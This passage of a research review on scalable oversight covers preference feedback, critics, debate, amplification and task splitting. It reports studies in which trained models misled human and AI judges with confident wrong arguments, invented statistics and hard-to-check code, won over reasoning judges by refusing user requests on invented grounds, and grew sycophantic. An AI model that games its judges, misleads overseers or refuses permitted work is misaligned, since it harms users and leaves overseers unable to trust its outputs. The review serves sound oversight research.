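One part of their evidence is in dispute. An offline policy can also act as a judge, because r_π assigns a score to any output. Swamy and colleagues found that these built-in judges predicted people's choices less accurately than separate reward models did, and attributed this to the difficulty of learning to generate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can become an accurate built-in judge while remaining almost as bad at generating as before.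 In their experiment, a model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. As a built-in judge it was right 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than a separate reward model, but it never generated a correct cycle.

Razin and colleagues think built-in judges do worse on ordinary text because they rely too much on the exact words, so what they learn about one answer may not carry over to a paraphrase. This weakens the case for the simple-judge explanation but doesn't explain why online training lost its advantage with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L, so the simple-judge explanation remains plausible but unproven.

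The experiments also don't compare judgments with demonstrations, since both routes learn from preferences. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to imitation by analogy, citing other studies in which learning a reward from demonstrations worked better than copying them. For tasks that people can't demonstrate, the backflip is more direct evidence.

Without a generator–verifier gap, online training was no longer better than offline training in these tests. This did little harm because the scores used for online training still came from the measure that defined success. Wrong judgments are a much worse problem for preference feedback.

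### What happens when judges are wrong too often

Training continues even when judges can no longer tell good work from bad. If they approve of confident arguments they cannot check, the policy learns to write confident arguments.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people. In one task, a model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The answers were judged by 35 people, who had three minutes per answer, and the programs by 10 students, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests.

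For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots' answers and the other on judgments of arguments like these. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then compared people's verdicts with the correct answers before and after training.

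| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. This wasn't for lack of effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests.

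The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models were right more often and misled people far less.

However, the set-up has serious flaws. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code in an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The policy saw only a short piece of it, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. This gave the policy little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

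Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward hacking did not return. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model.

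Wen's team defends the missing passage as a way to imitate people who have no time to check long documents, in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. That is reasonable to study, but it means the result is evidence about judges who lack essential information, not about preference feedback in general. The repeat experiment shows that the same training, with fewer restrictions, can make a model more accurate.

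### A judge can be stronger than the generator and still fail

Later experiments used AI judges, so researchers could vary the judge and check every verdict. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The model had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent.

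A simple identity shows how far approval and accuracy can separate. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

approval − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*.

The model started at about 21 percent accuracy, so the difference could be at most 79 points, and it reached 73.5. When the model could reason normally, it started at 84 percent, and the difference reached only 8.6 points. Preference feedback is therefore most vulnerable on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where people most need reliable oversight.

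Zhou found that requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the candidate's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9 percent to 1.2 percent. But this judge could solve most of the problems itself. Because it checked answers by doing the task again, this remedy requires ability *g* and loses the advantage of the generator–verifier gap.

The trouble may come from using a judge weaker than the generator, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether being stronger than the generator protects a judge from hacking. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics against seven judges that were at least as large, and trained one of the models against a smaller judge as well. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict without working through the problem.

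Judges came to accept wrong answers even when they were much better than the model at solving the problems. One judge could solve about 60 percent of the test problems, while the model it judged could solve 33 percent before training. After training, the judge accepted nearly all of the model's answers, and the model's accuracy had fallen to 9 percent. With the strongest judge, the model's accuracy did not collapse, but it did not improve either, and the judge still came to accept about half of the wrong answers. In one answer it accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

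How deeply training fooled a judge correlated more strongly with the judge's initial accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones (−0.69) than with its lead over the generator (−0.30). With only 12 pairings of judge and generator, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. But a judge six times the size of its generator was fooled about three times as quickly as a more accurate judge that was only five times the size of its own.

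Training on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it didn't improve when trained on their judgments. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct answers, so only its losses in accuracy can be attributed to the judges.

Letting judges reason helps, but it can also make it harder to notice when a policy is exploiting them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to agree with a much larger model, the reference judge. As policies trained under judges that did not reason, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from the reference judge fell. Policies trained under reasoning judges scored very well with the reference judge too, but they did so by refusing the user's request on invented grounds and then declaring the refusal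 appropriate.

In one of these cases, the policy had 8 billion parameters and the reference judge had 120 billion. The same trick also won about 90 percent of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by another strong model. The two kinds of judge had agreed with the reference judge to a fairly similar degree on a fixed set of outputs, so an ordinary accuracy test gave little indication of how differently they would behave in training.

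### How large a gap does preference feedback need?

Preference feedback beats direct training on the same comparisons only if judging outputs is simpler to learn than producing them. Using it safely requires a judge that is accurate enough in absolute terms, including on the outputs that training will eventually produce.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines how models learn to agree with users who are wrong. Training at first makes agreement more common if the answers that agree earn a higher average reward than the others. By the same reasoning, correct answers at first become more common if they earn a higher average reward than wrong ones.

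That condition is easy to meet, but meeting it at the start of training is not enough. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct and earn a reward of 0.7. Another 45 percent are clumsy mistakes that earn 0.2, and 5 percent are persuasive mistakes that earn 0.9. Correct answers earn far more than the average mistake, which earns 0.27. In a standard model of this training, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training.

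- With no training, 50 percent of answers are correct and the average reward is 0.49.
- At *β* = 5, 74 percent are correct and the average reward is 0.71.
- At *β* = 20, 15 percent are correct and the average reward is 0.87.

Moderate training removes clumsy mistakes, but stronger training favours mistakes that persuade the judge. No fixed size of gap is therefore enough for every amount of training. A judge who is right on average is enough when optimisation is weak, but when it is strong, the judge must score correct work above every mistake the generator can find. A judge working alone must do this for the whole output.

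The average reward rises throughout this example, so tracking it would not reveal the failure. Asking users may not reveal it either. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after preference training, while all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more common. Developers who check a few outputs themselves can make the same mistakes as the people whose judgments they used.

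Adding more judges can make the failure look like success. In Zhou's experiment, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Most of these researchers could see the failure because they had the correct answers. Liu and colleagues did not have them and found the problem by reading the outputs. A reader can spot a model's refusal to write a story more easily than an invented statistic.

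## How much better than the judge must a critic be?

With preference feedback, the judge usually has to find flaws unaided. With critique assistance, a model looks for flaws and the judge checks them, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The generator produces an answer.
2. A critic, which may be the same model, reads the question and the answer and describes any flaws.
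3. The judge decides which of the alleged flaws are real and gives a verdict on the answer.

The judge must still decide alone whether each reported flaw is real, how much it matters, and whether to accept the parts of the work the critic didn't mention.

The earlier toy inequality can include a critic. Suppose judging a piece of work unaided takes an ability of 95, because the judge has to find a subtle flaw, but confirming the flaw once it is pointed out takes only 70. An overseer at 80 cannot judge the work alone, but can with the help of a critic at 95 or above. If the critic is also at 80, it cannot find the flaw either, so the overseer has nothing to confirm.

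### Early experiments

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. People listed the flaws in each summary, either alone or after reading eight critiques. They listed about 50 percent more flaws with critiques. Some of these could have been false criticisms that people accepted too easily, so the researchers also used misleading summaries, each with a flaw planted by its writer. People found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with critiques. The summary writers considered about the same share of people's criticisms valid in both cases, 73 percent without critiques and 71 percent with them.

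The same researchers asked whether models can explain the flaws they detect. A model wrote two answers, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing between them:

- Generating: take either answer at random.
- Discriminating: take the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- Critiquing: have the model criticise both answers, and take the one with the less serious flaw, counting only flaws that a person confirms.

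The models were usually better at discriminating than generating, so they could often recognise their own weaker answers. For summaries, they were also better at discriminating than critiquing, and the difference was no smaller in larger models. The models seem to have had information about quality that they left out of their critiques, where a judge could have used it. But they may have been reacting to careless writing rather than to a particular flaw. For addition and reading-comprehension questions, they were better at critiquing than discriminating.

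Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied a looser kind of help, in which people questioned an unreliable chat assistant. On specialised exam questions, people scored 57 percent alone and 75 percent with the assistant, which scored 66 percent at best on its own. On questions about a long story, with five minutes per question, people scored 49 percent alone and 77 percent with the assistant, which scored 67 percent on its own. The results exclude two of the ten participants, who did better alone than the assistant did.

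The participants did well when they could check what the assistant told them. They asked for a quotation and looked for it in the story, or asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation and watched for contradictions. When they lacked the knowledge to check, they sometimes accepted confident false claims. On the exam questions, their combined votes with the highest confidence were right 81 percent of the time.

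### The cost of invented flaws

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs, wrote down what they had done, and ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained CriticGPT on these preference rankings. It caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

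CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating this much for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's effect, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged.

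However, CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough and contained fewer invented bugs. The human judges therefore improved the critic's precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) but not its recall (the share of real flaws that it reports).

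Invented flaws are still common. In *Counsel* (2026), human reviewers upheld about 60 percent of the errors that GPT-OSS-120B, one of the model critics, reported in the work of AI agents.

How much precision a critic needs depends on how hard its claims are to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI now uses on all its own code changes. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

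*pS* − *K* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0.

Here *p* is the chance that the flaw is real, *S* is what catching it saves, *K* is the cost of checking the claim, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Rearranging gives

*p* > (*K* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes and a false alarm does 20 minutes' worth of damage. The critic needs to be right 37.5 percent of the time if a claim takes 10 minutes to check, and 87.5 percent of the time if it takes 50. At 60 minutes or more, even a perfect critic isn't worth consulting. For a catastrophic flaw, *S*, the saving from catching it, would be so large that almost any warning is worth checking, as long as the judge has time for all of them.

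OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Developers change their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models, each with a debater and a weaker judge. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. Hidden tests or a hidden solution supplied the ground truth.

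The stronger model proposed an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer, and the two argued their positions over two rounds. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. Neither format forced a model to defend an answer it had not chosen. Doing so would have made the baseline artificially weak.

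The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each kind of answer, correct or wrong, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. If 75 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 75 percent. Its F1 is 0.86 for correct answers but 0 for wrong ones, since it never identified any, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

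| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Correct verdicts the judge had checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
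| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because those instructions improved the verdicts it reached without a critic. For the three pairs that gained, debate reduced by 7 to 10 points the share of cases in which the judge approved a wrong answer. That is useful for training, where approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

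Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held for these three pairs and failed for the other two. First, the critic must tell correct answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, despite being much larger. In the weaker Qwen pair, the critic was better by only 0.7 points.

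The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The critic objected that the program accepted impossibly small totals. The Qwen3.5-35B judge invented a test with three nodes and a total of 3, traced the program on it, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5. Without a critic, the same judge mostly reran the examples in the problem statement and approved the program.

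The gpt-oss judge handled another objection very differently. The critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99 percent confidence.

The critic's own generator–verifier gap did not predict which pairs would gain. Every debater was better at checking answers than at solving the problems, including the debaters in the two pairs that gained nothing. A wide gap can make checking easier for the judge as well as the critic, so the critic may still know nothing the judge would have missed.

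A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later arguments in 94 to 99 percent of cases. For the Gemini pair, stopping after the critic's opening cut the estimated cost from 49 cents to 13 cents per task. Giving the judge more to read did not produce the same benefit. When the researchers added a second consultant for the two Qwen pairs, one judge did not clearly improve and the other got worse.

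Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the results can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The pairs that gained were also the most capable. A single AI reviewer produced the figures for checking by reading the judges' reasoning, and no human spot-checked its work. The experiment measured only verdicts, not the effect of using them to train a model.

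### Equal critics and judges

These experiments don't establish a minimum lead that a critic needs over the judge. In the three successful pairs, judges scored 14 to 18.5 points higher when they read the critic's opening than they did on the answer alone, which brought them within 3 points of the critic's own score. The critic's lead was therefore roughly the most that the judge could gain.

Elasky and colleagues then replaced the judge in the first pair with the model that acted as proposer and critic, and kept the arguments unchanged. The judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score in debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3.3, and with the simpler instructions it was no longer statistically significant. An equally capable critic added little because the judge could already do most of what the critic did.

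This failure is gradual, and it is harmless if the judge is good enough alone. If both models are too weak for the task, an equal critic leaves the judge about as unreliable as before. The gpt-oss pair suggests a further danger, because its judge checked much less once a critic was present, although its score barely changed. A judge that has stopped checking would have little protection against a later critic that was less accurate or tried to mislead it.

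Because the judge and critic were so closely matched on these tasks, the critic's verdict alone would have been about as accurate. A separate judge is still useful if people trust it more than the critic, but its protection against a misleading critic depends on it checking the critic's claims.

People can stop checking too. Shah and colleagues warn that a person who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found signs of this when people checked factual statements by Google's Gemini. Showing them an AI assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much, while showing only its search results and quotations did not.

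That assistant was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people. The researchers gave people only the 280 of 1,918 statements on which the assistant was least confident. On these, the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3 percent of the time and the assistant 60.5 percent. Combining the assistant's confident verdicts with those of people who saw its evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. A judge who is weaker overall can therefore still help if the AI's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong. As people became more practised, however, the evidence stopped improving their verdicts.

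### When the critic finds nothing

The critics in the five pairs often missed flaws. They endorsed wrong answers in 7 to 20 percent of all cases, and of the answers they endorsed, 9 to 26 percent were wrong, depending on the pair. The 26 percent was for the Opus critic, which missed about half of the wrong answers. Its judge still gained more than any other, because 92 percent of the critic's objections were justified. Such a critic's objections are valuable, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is sound.

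The risk may be greater if the critic and the generator share blind spots. OpenAI's code reviewer often reviews code written by the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found it similarly effective on human-written and model-written code. But when they gave it less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on the model's code than on human-written code. They consider over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

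Some flaws are also hard to confirm after a critic has found them. Complex bugs can involve many lines of a program and be hard to explain simply, and McAleese and colleagues did not test critics on these. One example from the discussion of Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* was a bug that takes a complicated test to demonstrate. The judge may then need a second assistant to check the test for errors.

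## Can one hard judgment be split into many easy ones?

A judgment that is too hard for one person may split into parts that are each easy enough, as happens on a small scale when a second assistant checks the first one's evidence. The generator–verifier gap for the whole task can then be close to zero, as long as people can still judge the parts and combine them.

### Amplification and the ideal tree

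In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, a human expert H trains a model X to answer questions:

1. H receives a question and asks X an easier subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers, and H uses the answer to choose the next subquestion.
3. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines what X has said into an answer to the original question.
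4. X trains to give that answer directly.
5. The cycle repeats with the improved X.

At first X's answers are useless, so H correctly answers only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers, which lets it help H with slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the examples that X trains on.

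Suppose H wants to know which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H might ask X to compare their costs, their usefulness and their risks. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The question about construction splits into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs. H's idea of a good transit system affects the judgment through the choice of subquestions and the weight H gives each answer.

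*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with access to a model M. In the simplest form of amplification, M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). If this worked perfectly and went on forever, M would answer exactly as the person with access to M would. Christiano calls this ideal result HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is equivalent to a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on forever. Each copy does a little of the work and passes on the rest, until the questions are small enough to answer directly.

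Nobody could build HCH, but it separates two questions about amplification: whether such a tree of people would give good answers, and whether a trained model would give the same answers as the tree.

### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, people judge finished work instead of combining answers. Leike and colleagues describe a sequence of agents in which the user trains the first, A₁, by judging its work unaided. A₁ then helps the user to judge A₂'s work, A₂ helps with A₃'s, and so on. For example, to train an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, the user could have assistants check whether the experiments were sound, the paper reports the results accurately and the findings are new. Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent whose work it helps to judge.

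Both schemes assume that the task can be split usefully and that somebody can find out how. In recursive reward modelling, the split must also cover every aspect of the work. If nobody judges one aspect, training can push it in any direction. For instance, an agent could learn to invent data if nobody checked its papers for invented data. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation while another looks for aspects the first has missed.

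The judge must also be able to assess each part, and combining the parts must be easier than doing the whole task unaided. For example, someone who compares transit systems on cost and service separately must still decide how much extra cost better service is worth.

The gap has to exist at every step, but it can be small. Amplification works as long as a person coordinating several copies of the model being trained does better than one copy alone. According to Christiano and colleagues, ten copies that together do only 10 percent better than one would still give the model something to learn from.

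The earlier toy inequality shows how a small gap can add up over repeated rounds. If judging takes 95 percent of the ability needed to do the work, an overseer at 80 can judge systems up to about 84. Suppose a system at 84, once trained, lets the overseer judge whatever a person at 84 could. The next system can then reach about 89, and the tenth about 134. With no gap, the limit stays at 80 however many rounds there are. This calculation ignores errors, which each round can pass on to the next.

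### How quickly do errors grow?

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next. A simple example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that a question splits into four subquestions, each of these splits into four more, and the splitting continues for five levels below the original question. The tree then has

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

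nodes, each of them a small task. If each node goes wrong with probability 0.1 percent, and any error ruins the final answer, the chance that the whole tree is right is

0.999¹³⁶⁵ ≈ 26 percent.

Now add a local check at every node that catches nine errors in ten, and suppose that the node then gets the task right. The error rate per node falls to 0.01 percent, and the chance that the whole tree is right rises to

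0.9999¹³⁶⁵ ≈ 87 percent.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent. If the nodes are copies of one model, many of them may share the same misunderstanding. When errors cluster this way, an error-free run is more likely for a given error rate, but checks are less useful, because a check that misses the misunderstanding in one node will probably miss it in the others.

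The other assumption is that there is no redundancy, so a single error anywhere is fatal. Some tasks tolerate errors. A slightly wrong maintenance estimate will rarely change which transit system is better. Where every step does matter, redundancy can be added, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). A model there answers each step repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

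*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

In the tree above, requiring a lead of two votes at each node would make the whole tree right 99.9 percent of the time, without any local check. If each step required a lead of nine votes, even a model that gets one step in ten wrong would have a 99.7 percent chance of finishing a million steps without an error.

Voting needs no generator–verifier gap, because nobody judges the answers. But it corrects only random errors. If the model usually makes the same mistake at some step, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. The answers also have to be easy to compare, and paragraphs, such as descriptions of a transit system, are harder to compare.

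### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. In another task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find the item's position after 32 shuffles, the expert asks where it is after 16, then asks where an item in that position goes after 16 more.

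Models trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert, depending on the task, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, the "expert" was a program hand-written to split each question, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split realistic questions.

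*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) split the task of summarising whole novels into smaller summarising tasks, with real people providing the feedback. A fixed procedure cut each book into short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary remained. The researchers trained the model on example summaries written by people and on people's comparisons between pairs of the model's summaries. Comparing two summaries was about three times as fast as writing one, so there was a generator–verifier gap even for single passages.

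People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they never had to read the book. Without the split, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15 percent received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. Ratings for whole books were clearly lower than for any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level.

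Splitting the task caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. This means a dance, which is clear from the rest of the chapter but not from the passage alone, and the model reported a marriage proposal. A person who saw only the passage could reasonably have approved that summary. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, and the theme would then be missing from the summary of the whole book.

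### Splitting the verdicts but not the evidence

One way to avoid losing context is to show every judge the whole work and divide only the questions about it. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested this on AI judges that had to decide whether a piece of work met many criteria. They divided the criteria into groups and had the same model judge each group in a separate run. They compared this with a single run that judged all the criteria, using either an ordinary amount of computation or as much as all the separate runs combined.

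Human experts had already graded the work. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with their grades, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Work and judge | Single run | Single run, full budget | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to replicate a research paper, 116 criteria (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal work, 13 tasks (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
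| Reports of 187 clinical trials, 22 questions each (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

Splitting partly made up for a less capable judge. On the replication attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 with separate runs, while the stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 in an ordinary single run and 0.75 with the full budget. On the clinical trials, the stronger judges gained nothing, apparently because they could already handle 22 questions at once. Splitting can also make judges harder to mislead, mainly when they would otherwise accept criteria without examining them properly.

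Splitting judgments further did not always improve them. In one comparison, judging criteria in groups of 32 produced a kappa of 0.86, while judging them one at a time produced 0.73 and used about 23 times as much input. When Akinwande and colleagues broke individual criteria into smaller checks, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. It clearly improved on only one dataset, whose criteria divided naturally into checkable parts. The evidence is therefore much stronger for dividing a long list of judgments than for dividing a single hard one.

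### How many easy checks are enough?

Even when a claim divides into easy checks, someone has to decide how many must pass before accepting it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how many are needed when a person questions a language model about an argument they could not have produced themselves. In the theory of interactive proofs, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. The paper replaces the usual verifier, an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly, with a person who can make mistakes.

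Let *q* be the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, whatever the model answers. Let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a bungled check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most

*Q* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*Q* after each passed check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim.

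Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule's guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to what has happened so far. If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/*Q* with probability at most *Q* and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it never rises. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and never rises on average has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

True claims are harder to protect from wrongful rejection, because each extra check adds another chance of error. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a*, the chance of accepting a true claim after *n* checks is only guaranteed to be at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

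Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, the model always answers adequately, and *δ* is 5 percent. A person who gets 99 percent of checks right needs five passes and is guaranteed to accept a true claim at least 95 percent of the time. A person who gets 90 percent right needs six passes, and the guarantee falls to 53 percent. The local checks therefore have to be very easy, even though each one provides only weak evidence.

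Zhang and colleagues compare several small checks with one complete check on the task of verifying the product of two matrices. Redoing the multiplication would show whether the product is right, but it is laborious and people make mistakes. A shorter test multiplies the matrices by a random vector and catches a wrong product at least half the time. The researchers aim to accept at most 5 percent of wrong products and at least 90 percent of right ones. Under their assumptions about human effort, five short tests meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3 percent of wrong products and at least 91.1 percent of right ones. Repeating the full multiplication with the same total effort misses the first target, because it accepts 6.2 percent of wrong products. But if the full multiplication takes half the effort they assumed, it meets both targets too. These figures come from a model of human effort,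 and no people took part.

Splitting is much less useful when a flaw may be confined to one part of the work. The paper's running example is a conference schedule that must have no clashes. If the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking one at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the clash. Requiring the schedule to pass 299 random checks, some of them repeats, would reduce the chance of accepting it to 5 percent. Checking each requirement once would take less work and be certain to find the clash.

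The guarantee also requires a known value of *q*. A random draw from a complete list of requirements provides one, and so does the matrix test. For a ten-year strategy, nobody knows how likely a given question is to expose a bad plan, so passing many questions doesn't provide the guarantee.

### What can splitting miss?

Some insights may not divide into parts. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving a problem in pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but they reply that the split is needed only to produce training examples, and that the trained model can find a more holistic method. This helps with efficiency, but the split still has to produce good answers to train on. A mathematician who has spent years on a problem may not be able to say which subquestions would lead a newcomer to the same idea.

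Because people are limited in how well they can split up tasks, *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI to split them into parts that a human-level AI can judge. People would then depend on the stronger AI's choice of parts, and they might find it easier to spot a mistake in one part than to notice that a part is missing.

Judging parts in isolation can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. An argument may also be obfuscated, meaning it contains an error that nobody can find with reasonable effort.

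Delegation can also compound misunderstanding. Wentworth raises this objection to HCH, which he calls "the infinite bureaucracy" in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. In the discussion, he imagines a company where 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and the worker who made one small connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was to blame. Finding out would be a large project in itself, so the worker has no easy local check.

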